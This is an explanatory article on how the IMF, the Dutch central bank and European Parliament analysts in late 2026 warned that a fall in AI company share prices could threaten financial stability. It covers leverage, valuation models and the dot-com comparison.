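# The IMF, the Dutch central bank and European Parliament analysts on AI as a risk to financial markets

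## What a financial stability warning is, and who issues one

A financial stability warning is a public statement in which a central bank or another official body identifies a danger to the whole financial system, the banks, funds, insurers and markets through which a society saves, borrows and pays. Most appear in reports that these bodies publish once or twice a year. In November 2026, the head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the Dutch central bank (De Nederlandsche Bank, DNB) and a research unit of the European Parliament all identified a steep fall in the share prices of artificial intelligence companies as such a danger. Gore-Langton (2026) reported the Dutch warning in *DNB warns AI, cyberattacks and debt could rock financial system*, and Προκοπίου (2026) reported the Parliament's analysis in *Ευρωκοινοβούλιο* for the Cypriot news site Philenews.

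A financial stability warning is a claim that if share prices fell, the damage might spread beyond the people who own the shares. This is a more limited claim than a forecast of a crash. Whether the damage would spread depends mostly on who has borrowed from whom.

### Why a fall in share prices is usually not a crisis

Financial stability is the ability of the financial system to keep lending, making payments and insuring through a shock. The US Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) defines it as households, communities and businesses being able to get the financing they need, even after something has gone badly wrong. The definition does not include share prices. A correction (a marked fall in asset prices after a rise, by convention often 10% or more for shares) can make shareholders much poorer while banks keep lending and employers keep paying wages.

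A company owes its shareholders no fixed sum, so it breaks no promise when its share price halves. A deposit or a loan, however, is a promise to pay a stated amount. A bank that loses enough on its investments cannot repay its depositors and lenders in full, and once they suspect this, each has a reason to withdraw their money before the others do.

The two American busts of the 2000s show how much this matters. Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014, compared them in *Some Reflections on the Crisis and the Policy Response* (2012). In the dot-com crash, the fall in internet company shares that began in 2000, US stock market wealth fell by $8.3 trillion, or 46%, between early 2000 and the third quarter of 2002, according to a footnote to the speech reposted by ForexLive. A short and mild recession followed, with no major financial instability. The subprime mortgages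 (home loans to borrowers with weak credit) that set off the crisis of 2007–09 totalled well under $1 trillion in 2007, by the data of the time. World stock markets sometimes lose more in a single day than lenders lost on subprime loans in the entire crisis.

The dot-com losses were larger than the mortgage losses but did less harm. Bernanke's main explanation is that many different kinds of investors shared the dot-com losses, while the mortgage losses fell on a small number of highly leveraged companies, such as banks and broker-dealers (firms that trade securities for themselves and for clients).

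Leverage is the use of borrowed money to invest, which enlarges both gains and losses. Suppose a couple buy a €400,000 house with €40,000 of savings and a €360,000 mortgage. A 10% rise in the price doubles their savings, and a 10% fall wipes them out. If the price falls by 20%, they owe €40,000 more than the house is worth, and their lender is at risk of a loss too. Neighbours who had paid cash for the same house would lose €80,000 but have no debt. Most dot-com shareholders were in roughly the same position as the neighbours.

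The firms at the centre of the 2008 crisis were more like the indebted couple, and much of their debt fell due within days. Many borrowed in the repo market, where a firm hands over securities as collateral for a short loan and the lender advances a little less than the securities are worth. The difference is called the "haircut". For example, with a 5% haircut, a firm can borrow $95 million against bonds worth $100 million. If nervous lenders raise the haircut to 20%, the firm can borrow only $80 million against the same bonds and has to find $15 million at once, usually by selling assets. Its sales push prices down, which makes other holders of similar assets look weaker, and lenders raise haircuts again or refuse to lend at all. According to Bernanke, this spiral was at full strength around the near-failure of the investment bank Bear Stearns in March 2008, and again that September.

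Bernanke (2018) later concluded that the recession was unusually severe mainly because the panic in these funding markets cut off the supply of credit. He had led much of the rescue that this finding helps to justify, and some other economists give more weight to household debt. In both accounts, borrowing is central and the fall in prices is not a sufficient explanation by itself.

The size of a possible fall in AI shares is therefore a fairly poor guide to the danger to the system, which also depends on who would bear the loss and how much of the money they invested was borrowed. Boris Vujčić, vice-president of the European Central Bank (ECB), made a similar point in his foreword to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026). Even if banks have no material exposure of their own to an AI correction, he wrote, they could suffer through their links with non-banks (other financial firms,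 such as investment funds, hedge funds, insurers and pension funds).

### Vulnerabilities, triggers and the missing date

Bernanke's comparison relies on a distinction between triggers and vulnerabilities that now structures most official work on the subject. A trigger is the event that starts the trouble, such as the collapse of subprime lending. A vulnerability is an existing weakness that lets the trouble spread and grow. The vulnerabilities he listed for 2008 included high leverage, dependence on short-term funding, poor risk management and gaps in regulation.

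The Federal Reserve bases its monitoring on the same distinction but calls the trigger a "shock". Its staff concentrate on vulnerabilities because economists can watch them build up or recede, while shocks are hard to predict. They track asset prices that are high compared with fundamentals or history, heavy borrowing by businesses and households, and heavy leverage among financial firms. They also track funding that investors can withdraw at short notice from firms whose assets take time to sell. If investors withdraw, a firm may have to accept "fire sale" prices, well below what a patient seller would get, and its losses then spread to others who hold the same assets.

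The Federal Reserve's survey of market contacts shows how quickly opinion about triggers can change. In autumn 2025, none of those surveyed named an oil shock among the main risks to US financial stability. By spring 2026, after war broke out in the Middle East, 70% did. The share naming AI rose from 30% to 50% over the same period.

The IMF takes the same approach. In the foreword to its April 2026 stability report, its financial counsellor Tobias Adrian wrote that policymakers' task "is not to predict the next shock" but to understand vulnerabilities and rebuild buffers. The October edition applied this to three risks: an AI-driven correction, a sharper rise in government bond yields, and cyberattacks (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026, *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*). *IMF呼吁采取行动防范三大金融稳定风险* (耿 and 刘, 2026), written for the Chinese news agency Xinhua,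 summarised the reasoning that these risks need not threaten stability by themselves but can become systemic if existing weaknesses amplify them and the supply of credit suffers. A risk is systemic when trouble in one part of the financial system could disrupt the whole.

AI can be either a trigger or a vulnerability, which makes some of the warnings harder to compare than they look. Vamvakidis and Wu treat faltering AI investment and profits as a possible trigger. When the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), an EU body, assessed the danger of a market correction in March 2026, it named an escalation of the war in the Middle East as a key trigger. It said the weight of AI-related firms in the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies, could speed up the fall. The two descriptions can both be right, because high prices and heavy borrowing are vulnerabilities and a run of disappointing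 earnings would be a trigger.

Stability reports do not include a date for the next shock, because nobody can predict when it will be triggered. When DNB published its report in November 2025, its president, Olaf Sleijpen, said that shocks would certainly come and that the open question was "when and where" (DNB, *Financial stability outlook remains concerning*, 2025). Some bodies grade the level of risk instead. In its spring 2026 *Financial Stability Report*, DNB kept the Netherlands under "code amber" and set out the main risks in a table. The ESRB has three levels, "systemic", "elevated systemic" and "severe systemic", and in March 2026 it assigned the highest to the risk of a sharp and disorderly market correction.

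A warning with no date or probability is very hard to prove wrong, and a body that repeats it every six months can point to it after any crash. The useful part of the warning is its description of the weaknesses, which outsiders can check against data.

### Who issues the warnings, and what they can do about them

The bodies differ a good deal in what they can do once they have spoken.

The IMF, which has some 190 member countries, lends to governments in difficulty and reviews its members' economies. It monitors banks and markets and gives advice, but has no direct authority over them. Its main publication on financial stability began in March 2002 and now comes out twice a year. Recent autumn editions include the *Global Financial Stability Report* (2025) and the *Global Financial Stability Report, October 2026* (2026). Each surveys current risks and has chapters on particular topics, which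 in October 2026 were hedge funds and tokenization (the issuing of financial assets as digital tokens).

DNB supervises Dutch banks, insurers and pension funds, sharing the supervision of the largest banks with the ECB. It can require banks to hold more capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors and lenders are hit. DNB's *Financial Stability Report Autumn 2025* (2025) explains that the bank reports twice a year on the dangers to the Netherlands, publishing first in Dutch. The largest AI companies are American, however, so while DNB can make Dutch pension funds and banks better prepared for a fall in those companies' shares, it cannot restrain the share prices.

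The ECB sets interest rates for the countries that use the euro and directly supervises their largest banks. Its twice-yearly *Financial Stability Review* covers the whole euro area. The ECB publishes the review to make policymakers, the financial industry and the public aware of systemic risks, but nobody is required to act on it.

The EU set up the ESRB in 2010, in response to the 2008 financial crisis, to watch over its financial system as a whole. Before the crisis, Bernanke observed, regulators looked at the soundness of one firm or market at a time, and in most advanced economies no authority was responsible for limiting risks that arise from the behaviour of all of them together. Macroprudential policy, meaning rules that protect the whole financial system rather than single firms, is the response to that gap. Christine Lagarde, the president of the ECB, chairs the ESRB, and the heads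 of the national central banks sit on its board.

The ESRB can issue formal warnings and recommendations. These are not legally binding, but recipients of a recommendation must act on it or explain why they have not. In 2025, for example, the ESRB addressed stablecoins (digital tokens tied to a currency such as the dollar) that companies inside and outside the EU issue jointly. It called on the European Commission to treat such schemes as not permitted under EU law, or else to develop safeguards. The statements of November 2026 came from other bodies and carried no such duty to respond.

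The Economic Governance and EMU Scrutiny Unit (EGOV) is the least powerful of the five. "EMU" stands for economic and monetary union, the arrangement behind the euro. The unit's analysts are on the staff of the European Parliament and brief its members, above all those on the Committee on Economic and Monetary Affairs, who question the heads of the ECB and the ESRB in public. Lagarde appeared before them as ESRB chair on 3 December 2025. EGOV supervises no one, and its papers are not official positions of the Parliament. Its analysis of 23 November 2026 ("the Parliament briefing" below) matters because it reached people who write and amend financial law.

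Five similar warnings from these bodies are weaker evidence than five independent findings would be. The president of DNB sits on the ECB's governing council and on the ESRB's board, and a committee of European central banks and supervisors helps prepare the ECB's review. All of the bodies read the IMF's reports and look at many of the same prices.

### The vocabulary of prices and debt

Nearly every warning about AI shares mentions valuation, which is a company's price relative to its current or expected earnings. A €100 share in a company that expects to earn €4 per share over the next year trades at 25 times expected earnings. Buyers accept a high valuation when they expect earnings to grow, so they are largely betting on income that is years away.

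Investors work out what that income is worth now by marking it down by a yearly rate, called the discount rate. €100 due in ten years is worth about €68 today at a rate of 4%, and about €56 at 6%. Most discount rates start from the sovereign bond yield, the yearly return investors demand for lending to a government, because few other investments are as safe. Governments also matter because of their fiscal space, which is their ability to borrow and spend more in a crisis without losing lenders' trust.

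In the AI industry, hyperscalers are the few technology companies that build and run the largest data centres, including Microsoft, Amazon and Google. In circular financing, a supplier funds a customer that has promised to buy from it. For example, a chip maker might invest in an AI developer that then spends the money on chips.

### AI as an investment and AI as a tool

"AI risk" in finance can mean two things. The first is risk from the price and funding of AI companies. Investors may have paid or lent too much for a business that earns less than they hoped, and even a bank that uses no AI can lose money on a loan to a data centre. The second is risk from the use of AI inside financial firms. For instance, many banks might rely on the same model to approve loans or to trade, and all make the same mistake at once.

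The feared correction belongs to the first kind, and how well banks manage their own AI tools is a separate subject. The ECB's November 2026 review separates the two in much the same way, covering AI company valuations and debt in its main chapters and the adoption of AI by banks and other businesses in a special feature. They are connected, because slow or disappointing adoption across the economy would lower the earnings that investors expect from AI companies, and therefore the companies' share prices. The warnings also cover a third subject, AI-assisted cyberattacks, because one could happen while markets were already falling.

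## What the three bodies said in November 2026

Kristalina Georgieva, the IMF's managing director, gave a television interview on 19 November. Analysts at EGOV, a European Parliament unit, published a briefing for the Parliament's members on 23 November, and the Dutch central bank (DNB) issued its autumn stability warning the next day. The IMF had published its formal warning more than five weeks earlier, and its list of dangers reappears in both European statements.

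### The IMF's October report

In the *Global Financial Stability Report* of 13 October, IMF staff identified three growing risks: an AI-driven market correction, a sharper rise in sovereign bond yields, and cyberattacks. In their summary of the report, Vamvakidis and Wu wrote that these risks had been increasing even though markets had held up, the economy was growing solidly and company earnings were strong.

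They described an AI boom on which the world economy has come to rely. Spending on data centres and chips supports growth, and earnings at the companies leading the boom have risen exceptionally. If investment or profits falter, investors may have to lower some optimistic expectations, and the prices of assets linked to the AI industry could fall. Borrowing and circular financing could deepen the fall, because trouble at one company would reduce the revenue that others expect from it.

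Vamvakidis and Wu were less worried about part of the rise in bond yields. They attributed it to inflation pressure from energy prices, worries about government finances and, in some countries, faster growth than forecasters had expected. Faster growth is not bad news, and they accepted that yields may be moving back towards the levels that were usual before the 2008 crisis. They were concerned that one serious cyberattack on a large bank, payment system, cloud provider or software platform could spread through the firms connected to it.

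In the IMF's account, the risks also reinforce each other. Higher bond yields raise discount rates, which lowers the value of AI shares. They also lower the price of the bonds that financial firms pledge as collateral. A bond market shock could therefore trigger the AI correction even if nothing had gone wrong at any AI company. Vamvakidis and Wu added that policymakers have much less room than in the past to support the economy after a shock, because government debt is high and inflation pressure has returned.

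### Georgieva's interview of 19 November

Georgieva told Bloomberg Television in Shenzhen that she saw no "major correction" at that point but added that "we do expect perhaps a little bit more", according to EconoTimes' *IMF Chief Sees More AI Market Correction as Debt Risks Rise* (2026). She also called the enthusiasm for AI "way too high".

"A little bit more" is vague, but it most naturally means that prices had already slipped somewhat and that she expected a further, modest fall. This fits the ECB's reference to "recent volatility" in its review the day before. It also fits the fall in the Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies weighted towards technology, which dropped 590 points, or about 2%, to 26,517 on the day of the interview. She was probably not reacting to that drop, because New York is 13 hours behind Shenzhen and the American market would have opened late in her evening.

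Unlike most stability warnings, her remark is a forecast, though a mild one that she hedged with "perhaps". An answer in an interview also carries less weight than a report that IMF staff have spent months preparing. Readers who saw only that the head of the IMF expected more of a correction could easily have thought she was predicting a crash.

She was more worried about debt. She described arrangements in which chipmakers help finance their customers' purchases, and put the total at about $1 trillion, roughly two-thirds of it debt. "What is concerning is the speed with which it grows," she said, and she warned that the shift from equity (money from shareholders) to borrowing could become a risk to financial stability. Her estimate is close to the October report's figures of $300 billion in equity and $650 billion in debt, which add up to $950 billion, 68% of it debt. EconoTimes noted that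 nobody had reconciled the two sets of figures, but Georgieva was probably rounding the October numbers, in which case her estimate was not new evidence.

She was not hostile to AI or to investment in it, and gave the IMF's conservative estimate that AI could add half a percentage point to global growth. At a briefing in October, Vamvakidis had similarly said that markets had benefited partly from optimism over AI, but that "resilience is not safety".

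### The Parliament briefing of 23 November

EGOV's analysts wrote their briefing to prepare members of the Parliament for a public hearing on 30 November with Christine Lagarde, in her role as chair of the ESRB. Members did not vote on the briefing, so it does not represent the Parliament's position.

The analysts attributed the central warning to the IMF. As Προκοπίου reported, they listed the same three risks as the October report, in the same order. They said that high valuations and high hopes for growth and profits leave AI-related markets open to an abrupt correction. Concentrated investment, leverage and interlocking financial arrangements could worsen its effects, and it could spread to other kinds of assets.

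Their other main source was the ECB's *Financial Stability Review*, published five days earlier. In it, the ECB warned of a fall in the price of AI-related assets, pressure on public debt and geoeconomic tensions (conflicts that governments pursue through trade, energy and finance). These warnings largely overlap with the IMF's, but not completely. EconoTimes' *ECB says AI valuations and debt risks threaten financial stability* (2026) reported the ECB's view that banks were well placed to absorb shocks, while some non-banks were more vulnerable and had less developed safeguards.

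The analysts added a European emphasis, giving particular attention to government debt and listing the growing ties between banks and non-banks among the main sources of concern. Drawing on the ESRB's work, they pointed to countries that have shortened the average life of their public debt. These countries have to refinance more of it each year, so a rise in yields increases their interest costs sooner. High energy prices and inflation add to this danger.

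All of this is useful to a politician preparing for a hearing. But the briefing summarises IMF and ECB reports and adds little evidence of its own that an AI correction would threaten the financial system. If the IMF has overestimated the danger, EGOV's analysts have repeated the mistake.

### DNB on shocks that coincide

DNB put its main message in the title of its press release, *Samenloop risico’s maakt financieel stelsel kwetsbaarder* (2026), which the bank translates as "Confluence of risks compounds financial system's vulnerability". DNB's president, Olaf Sleijpen, said the systemic risk lay mainly in a "potentially dangerous confluence of shocks", such as cyberattacks, a stock market correction and the impact of higher interest rates.

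These are the same three risks the IMF named, but Sleijpen treated the correction as one of several shocks and saw the danger in two or more arriving together. In his view, the financial system is also less protected than it used to be because governments have limited fiscal space, so shocks can spread faster and further. Gore-Langton reported that DNB compared the situation with the coronavirus pandemic, when governments had more money to spend on a rescue than they would have now.

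How worrying this is depends on whether the shocks are connected. Suppose a sharp rise in yields and an AI correction each have a 10% chance of happening in a given year. If they are unrelated, the chance of both happening in the same year is 1%. If a rise in yields increases the chance of a correction to 50%, the chance of both is 5%. These numbers are invented, and DNB's public statement gave no probability. The IMF's point about discount rates is a good reason to think the reality is closer to the second case. The connection between cyberattacks and the other two shocks is less obvious, although an attack would do more harm to a system already under strain.

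DNB also acknowledged that the Netherlands has a fairly small direct stake in AI investment, around €13.5 billion. It argued that complex financial structures and leverage can spread losses far from where they began, with effects that are hard to predict. This concern is reasonable, but the same lack of visibility that could hide a large loss also makes it hard to show that one is likely.

Gore-Langton wrote of an "AI economic bubble" and a "severe threat" when summarising the warning, but Sleijpen used the milder phrase "a stock market correction" in the statement he quoted. The difference matters because calling something a bubble implies that its price has no sound justification. A central bank can worry about a correction without claiming that. In the foreword to the ECB's review, for example, Vujčić wrote only that current valuations depend on "very ambitious earnings expectations",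 which companies might still meet.

### What Lagarde told the Parliament

Lagarde had been talking to members of the economic committee about AI for some time before they received EGOV's briefing. At a hearing on 28 September, she warned them about the debt of AI companies, as Torbidoni (2026) reported in *Lagarde mette in guardia dalla 'bolla' dell'IA*. She also said there that fast and widespread adoption of AI could raise productivity by 0.3% to 0.4% a year for a decade.

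Two members, Eero Heinäluoma and Jonás Fernández, followed this up in writing, asking how AI financing affects governments' borrowing costs. Lagarde (2026) replied on 6 November that bond sales by hyperscalers had so far had no significant effect on government bond yields in the EU. She cautioned that AI companies were likely to borrow far more in the coming years and that the effect was uncertain. She thought governments could best protect themselves by keeping their finances sound.

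Lagarde was similarly measured in public later that month. When the ECB published its review on 18 November, il Giornale's *Bce, torna l’allarme sull’AI. Ma Lagarde stempera* (2026) quoted her in its headline as saying that AI was not a bubble. Two days later, EconoTimes' *Lagarde Says AI-Amplified Cyber Threat Is Her Biggest Concern for Finance* (2026) reported that cyber threats amplified by AI were her biggest immediate concern for global finance. So a week and a half before members were due to question her at the hearing, she ranked a different AI-related danger above a fall in share prices.

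On 30 November she appeared before the committee as both president of the ECB and chair of the ESRB. The ECB published the opening remarks she made as its president under the title *Hearing of the Committee on Economic and Monetary Affairs* (2026). She told members that euro area growth in 2026 would probably exceed the ECB's September forecast, partly because of AI. Businesses around the world are investing in AI, and this has helped European manufacturers, digital services and exporters, according to the Greek broadcaster Skai. But she expected higher borrowing costs, expensive energy, geopolitical tensions and tariffs to hold back growth in the following months.

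This complements the warnings by showing what Europe could lose. If AI investment is supporting European exports, a sudden stop in that investment would hurt companies that have never issued or bought an AI share. It would affect jobs and output through trade, even if banks and funds came through it well.

As ESRB chair, she took up the second of the IMF's risks. Radiocor's *Esrb*, a short dispatch from an Italian news agency, quoted her as saying that the risk on sovereign debt had "certainly" increased. She said the problem calls for governments to respect the EU's budget rules, which exist to deal with such risks. Her answer matches the advice in her letter three weeks earlier and places responsibility on national governments, which set their own budgets, rather than on the ESRB or the ECB.

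The hearing was Lagarde's last before the committee as head of the ECB. Bonini (2026), in *Ho fiducia nel futuro, lascio una BCE forte*, described her farewell as confident and optimistic and gave her final day in office as 7 February 2027. Members who want to press the ESRB on AI after that date will have to question someone else.

### How far the three statements are independent

The table compares the statements on what could start the trouble, what each body stressed and how sure it was.

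| | IMF | Parliament briefing | DNB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Staff report, 13 October; interview with Georgieva, 19 November | Staff analysis for members, 23 November | Central bank warning, 24 November |
| Possible trigger | Disappointing AI investment or profits | Lower expectations for AI, following the IMF | Several possible shocks, with no single one in the lead |
| Emphasis | Leverage, circular financing and the speed at which debt is growing | Government debt, and ties between banks and non-banks in Europe | Shocks that coincide while governments have little fiscal space |
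| Confidence | No major correction in view, "perhaps a little bit more" | Relays the conditional warnings of the IMF and ECB | Effects could spread fast and are hard to predict |

The three bodies agree that a correction could do wider damage, but none of them estimated the probability of a large one. Only Georgieva said what she expected to happen next, and she expected something small. The three statements are therefore much better evidence about how a fall might spread than about whether one is coming.

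They also amount to fewer than three separate judgements. The briefing openly relies on the IMF and the ECB, and Georgieva's interview was based on work her staff had published in October. Of the three bodies, only the IMF and DNB made their own assessments. The briefing also draws on a third assessment, the ECB's review.

DNB's warning came six weeks after the IMF's October report and covered the same three subjects, but DNB's statements from earlier in the year suggest that it did not simply borrow the IMF's list. In May, DNB, the Dutch markets authority (AFM) and the government's economic policy bureau (CPB) warned members of the Dutch parliament about a "toxic cocktail" of risks, including a sudden market correction and AI-driven cyberattacks, according to DutchNews' *Dutch financial watchdogs warn of “toxic” risks from war and AI* (2026). DNB's spring announcement, *heightened risk of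 cyber attacks and market corrections due to geopolitical unrest* (2026), listed the same two dangers in its title.

DNB therefore held most of this view before the IMF's October report appeared, but it probably did not form the view in isolation. The IMF had published an article on AI and cyberattacks on 7 May, and Sleijpen is in regular contact with other central bankers through his seats at the ECB and the ESRB.

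Agreement among the three bodies is stronger evidence on some questions than on others. Each central bank can collect data from the firms it supervises, so the IMF could not easily have produced DNB's figure for Dutch exposure by itself. That figure is one of the more reassuring facts in the November statements. The bodies have no such advantage in judging whether AI companies will earn enough to justify their share prices. Their officials all look at the same uncertain numbers, so they can be wrong in the same way.

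## Why AI share prices could fall sharply

AI share prices could fall sharply even if no AI company loses money. Investors are paying mostly for profits they expect many years from now, so a small change in those expectations can greatly reduce the price.

### How a share price depends on expected growth

The owner of a share has a claim on whatever the company pays its shareholders over the years, either as dividends or by buying back its own shares. The claim is worth the sum of those payouts, each marked down by the discount rate. Suppose a company will pay out D next year, the payout then grows at a rate g every year, and investors use a discount rate of r:

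price = D/(1 + r) + D(1 + g)/(1 + r)² + D(1 + g)²/(1 + r)³ + …

Each term is the previous one multiplied by (1 + g)/(1 + r). As long as growth is lower than the discount rate, the terms keep shrinking and the endless sum comes to

price = next year's payout / (discount rate − growth rate)

The Gordon growth model values a share at next year's payout divided by the difference between the discount rate and the payout's growth rate. With a discount rate of 8% and expected growth of 5%, a share that will pay out €1 next year is worth €1 / 0.03, or about €33. If investors come to expect growth of 4% instead, it is worth €1 / 0.04, or €25. The price falls by a quarter, even though investors still expect the payout to rise every year.

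The effect is this large because about three-quarters of the €33 comes from payouts more than ten years away. Shares in slow-growing companies are less sensitive. At 2% growth, the same share would be worth about €16.70, and losing a percentage point of growth would lower its price by only 14%. Adding a percentage point to the discount rate lowers the price as much as losing a point of growth, so higher bond yields can bring AI shares down.

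The model is a simplification, because no company can outgrow the economy for ever. Analysts usually forecast some years of fast growth followed by slower growth. AI companies are also spending heavily on data centres, which leaves them less to pay out now and makes their share prices depend even more on later years. More detailed models still lead to the same conclusion, that a share price based on expectations of fast growth has further to fall when investors change their minds.

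### How high and how concentrated prices are

A common long-run measure of valuation is the cyclically adjusted price-to-earnings ratio (CAPE), developed by the economist Robert Shiller. It divides the price of the S&P 500 by the average of the past ten years' earnings, adjusted for inflation, so that one unusually good or bad year does not distort the result. In August, *The AI boom*, by five ECB economists (Andersson, Breckenfelder and colleagues, 2026), found that the American CAPE was close to its historical peak. That peak, about 44, dates from December 1999, a few months before the dot-com crash began. Euro area shares had also become more expensive, but were still considerably cheaper relative to earnings than American ones.

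CAPE makes shares look more expensive than they are when earnings are growing fast, because it compares their price with a ten-year average of earnings that is far below what companies earn now. For example, if a company's earnings have grown by 20% a year for a decade, a share that costs 25 times its latest earnings has a CAPE of about 50. A high CAPE is therefore to be expected both in a bubble and in a boom with real, rapidly rising profits.

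In judging valuations, the IMF put somewhat more weight in 2026 than in 2025 on whether AI companies' profits would last. In October 2025, it wrote that, according to its staff's models, the valuations of risky assets had "again become stretched". The Irish Times' *Stock market ‘concentration risk’ now higher than dot-com bubble period, IMF warns* (2025) reported that share prices had recovered faster since April than earnings forecasts had risen. 金融界's *IMF报告称，AI资产调整、主权债收益率急剧上升和网络威胁构成三大突出风险* (2026) reported that the IMF's October 2026 report acknowledged that the companies at the core of the AI industry had been profitable so far, which had eased the pressure on valuations.

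Both institutions are also worried about how few companies account for the rise. In October 2025, the IMF judged that this concentration was greater than in the dot-com period. In November 2026, the ECB described "extreme market concentration in U.S. technology and AI-related firms" (quoted in Xinhua's *ECB warns of looming risks from AI valuations, sovereigns, geopolitics*, 2026). Investors often call the leading group the Magnificent Seven: Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla. At the end of 2025, they made up roughly a third of the S&P 500's value.

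Seven companies make up a third of the index, so a 30% fall in their shares would pull the index down by 10% even if the other shares did not move. Someone who bought an index fund to spread their risk over 500 companies has spread it much less than they thought. But a disappointment about AI would probably not hit all seven equally, because Apple sells mostly phones and Tesla mostly cars.

### What could set off a fall

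Most of the triggers that officials name would change one of the terms in the pricing formula. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review, November 2026* (2026) lists disappointing news about "the rate and form of AI adoption" as a possible trigger. Such news would lower investors' growth forecasts, as would the weaker or shorter-lived profits that the IMF considers.

The ECB also named two more specific triggers, according to The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026). One is concern about financing. An AI company that cannot borrow cheaply has to build fewer data centres, pay more interest or sell new shares, each of which leaves less for existing shareholders. The other is competition from cheaper AI models. A rival that offers nearly the same quality at a much lower price forces others to cut their prices, so AI could spread through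 the economy faster while its leading developers earn less.

In January 2025, Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, lost nearly $600 billion, or about 17% of its market value, in one day after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a capable model that it said had cost little to train. No bank failed, and Nvidia's shares reached new highs within months as investors decided that cheaper AI would increase demand for chips. The episode shows that a single piece of news can quickly change the price of a very large company, and that investors' first reaction can be wrong.

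The ECB had similarly warned in November 2025 that market sentiment could shift abruptly if AI companies' earnings disappointed. Earnings mostly met expectations over the following year, but share prices still became unsteady in autumn 2026. The Nasdaq-100 fell by 5.5% in the week to 16 October, according to EconoTimes' *Nasdaq 100 Drop Puts IMF Warning on AI Financing in Focus* (2026). On 5 November the three main American share indices had their largest one-day falls since April 2025. 第一财经's *IMF总裁：各国央行需考量AI驱动增长或放缓* (2026) reported that analysts blamed both the political shift in the US midterm elections and overheated AI investment, so it is hard to say how much of the fall was due to AI.

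By 19 November, the day of Georgieva's interview in Shenzhen, the Nasdaq-100 had lost more than 4% in the month and was heading for its worst November since 2008, according to the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah (2026). Georgieva said in the interview that a further limited correction would put markets on a more sustainable path. On this view, a small fall helps because it lowers prices before investors borrow even more against them. She did not explain what would stop a small fall from becoming a large one.

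### The ECB economists' argument that a correction is likely

Andersson and colleagues published their study on the ECB's blog on 17 August 2026, as their own view and not the bank's. They argued that a correction is likely whether or not AI shares are in a bubble. This claim is unusual because people who deny there is a bubble normally mean that prices have no particular reason to fall.

Railways in the 19th century, electricity and radio in the 1920s and the internet in the 1990s all changed the economy, and in each case the shares of the companies involved rose strongly and then fell sharply. Andersson and colleagues offered two explanations for this pattern, one in which investors are rational and one in which they are not.

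In the rational account, uncertainty itself raises the price of a new technology's shares, because shareholders can lose no more than they put in, while their possible gains are very large and have no clear limit. The economists gave Nvidia as an example. Its share price has risen 20-fold since 2022, and they said investors had rationally seen a chance that it would become the next Google.

The pricing formula shows why this works. In the earlier example, a share pays out €1 next year and the discount rate is 8%. If growth is equally likely to be 4% or 6%, the share is worth €25 in the first case and €50 in the second, an average of €37.50. This is more than the €33 it would be worth if everyone were sure of 5% growth, because growth of 6% raises the price by more than growth of 4% lowers it.

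If a new technology fails while it is still small, its shareholders lose money but the rest of the economy carries on. Investors who own many different shares lose little, so they ask for little extra return for holding shares in it. As the technology spreads, its success or failure affects wages, profits and jobs everywhere, and investors can no longer avoid the risk by owning other assets. They then demand a higher risk premium, the extra yearly return they want for holding a risky asset instead of a safe one. A higher premium raises the discount rate, which lowers the share price.

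Adoption also brings good news about profits, which raises the share price while a higher discount rate lowers it. Suppose investors learn that growth will be 6%, the better outcome. At the old discount rate of 8%, the share would rise from €37.50 to €50. But if the technology has by now spread so widely that investors want 9%, the share is worth only €33. That is a third below the peak and less than the starting price, although the technology did as well as anyone in the example had hoped. With growth of 7%, the price would have stayed at €50. Andersson and colleagues likewise say that in the past the higher premium has usually outweighed the good news, unless profits grew strongly enough to make up for it.

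The rational account comes from Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi's paper *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (2009), which the ECB economists cited. In their model, a new technology starts on a small scale while the rest of the economy keeps using the old one. Nobody knows how productive the new technology is, but people learn by watching it, and if they become confident enough, they pay to convert the whole economy to it. Share prices in the new sector rise at first on good news, then fall as large-scale adoption becomes probable, because a risk confined to a small sector is becoming one that everybody shares. Pástor and Veronesi found support for this in American railways before the Civil War and the internet between 1992 and 2005. In the model, the boom and bust are largest when a technology's productivity is highly uncertain and the technology spreads fast, and both conditions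 seem to fit AI well.

However, the model gives less support for calling a fall "likely". Its investors cannot predict the fall, because if they could, they would sell at once and the price would already be lower. The pattern is visible only in hindsight, in technologies that succeeded. Many other inventions attracted investors but failed while they were still small, and they are not remembered as revolutions. The three historical cases have the same problem, since the economists chose them from among technologies that did transform the economy.

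Andersson and colleagues accepted that nobody can know the timing in advance and that such patterns can only be identified with hindsight. The case for a likely correction also assumes that AI will spread through the whole economy and that investors have not yet allowed for the extra risk this brings. The first assumption is quite plausible, but the second is harder to judge. The IMF already describes a world economy that relies on AI investment, and investors read its reports, so part of the higher risk premium may already be reflected in share prices.

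The behavioural account avoids this difficulty by assuming that investors make mistakes. Overconfident buyers bid shares up beyond what future profits can justify, and some pay a high price because they expect to sell to someone even more optimistic. When confidence fades, prices can fall further and faster than in the rational case. But this account predicts a fall only if today's buyers are overconfident, which is disputed.

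The study is therefore a good argument against the belief that shares are safe if the technology is real. It does not estimate how large a correction would be or how soon it might come, and its boom-and-bust chart is stylised. The economists added that if AI proves transformative enough, valuations could be much higher in future than now, even after a correction.

They saw less danger of a crash that starts in Europe. Older industries dominate the euro area's stock markets, and shares in its digital companies do not appear overvalued. Productivity in its information and communication technology sector is rising. But American and European shares have usually moved together, so if American prices fell, European prices would probably fall too.

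### The comparison with the dot-com boom

The ECB also compared the AI boom with the dot-com years in its November 2026 review. It was concerned that extreme optimism and high profit forecasts could end in a sharp correction, as Kitson (2026) reported in *ECB fears AI bubble and draws comparison with dotcom crash*. Very large initial public offerings (IPOs), in which companies first sell shares to the public, have also returned. A wave of these could be a sign of the exuberance typical of the last stage of a boom, according to Euronews' *ECB draws parallels between AI boom and dotcom bubble* (2026).

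IPOs may be a warning sign for share prices. Founders and early investors know their company better than the public does, and they prefer to sell when they think the price is good. Buyers of the new shares may also have to sell other shares to pay for them. But a company that needs tens of billions for data centres might go public only because private investors cannot supply that much, and raising the money from shareholders is safer for the financial system than borrowing it.

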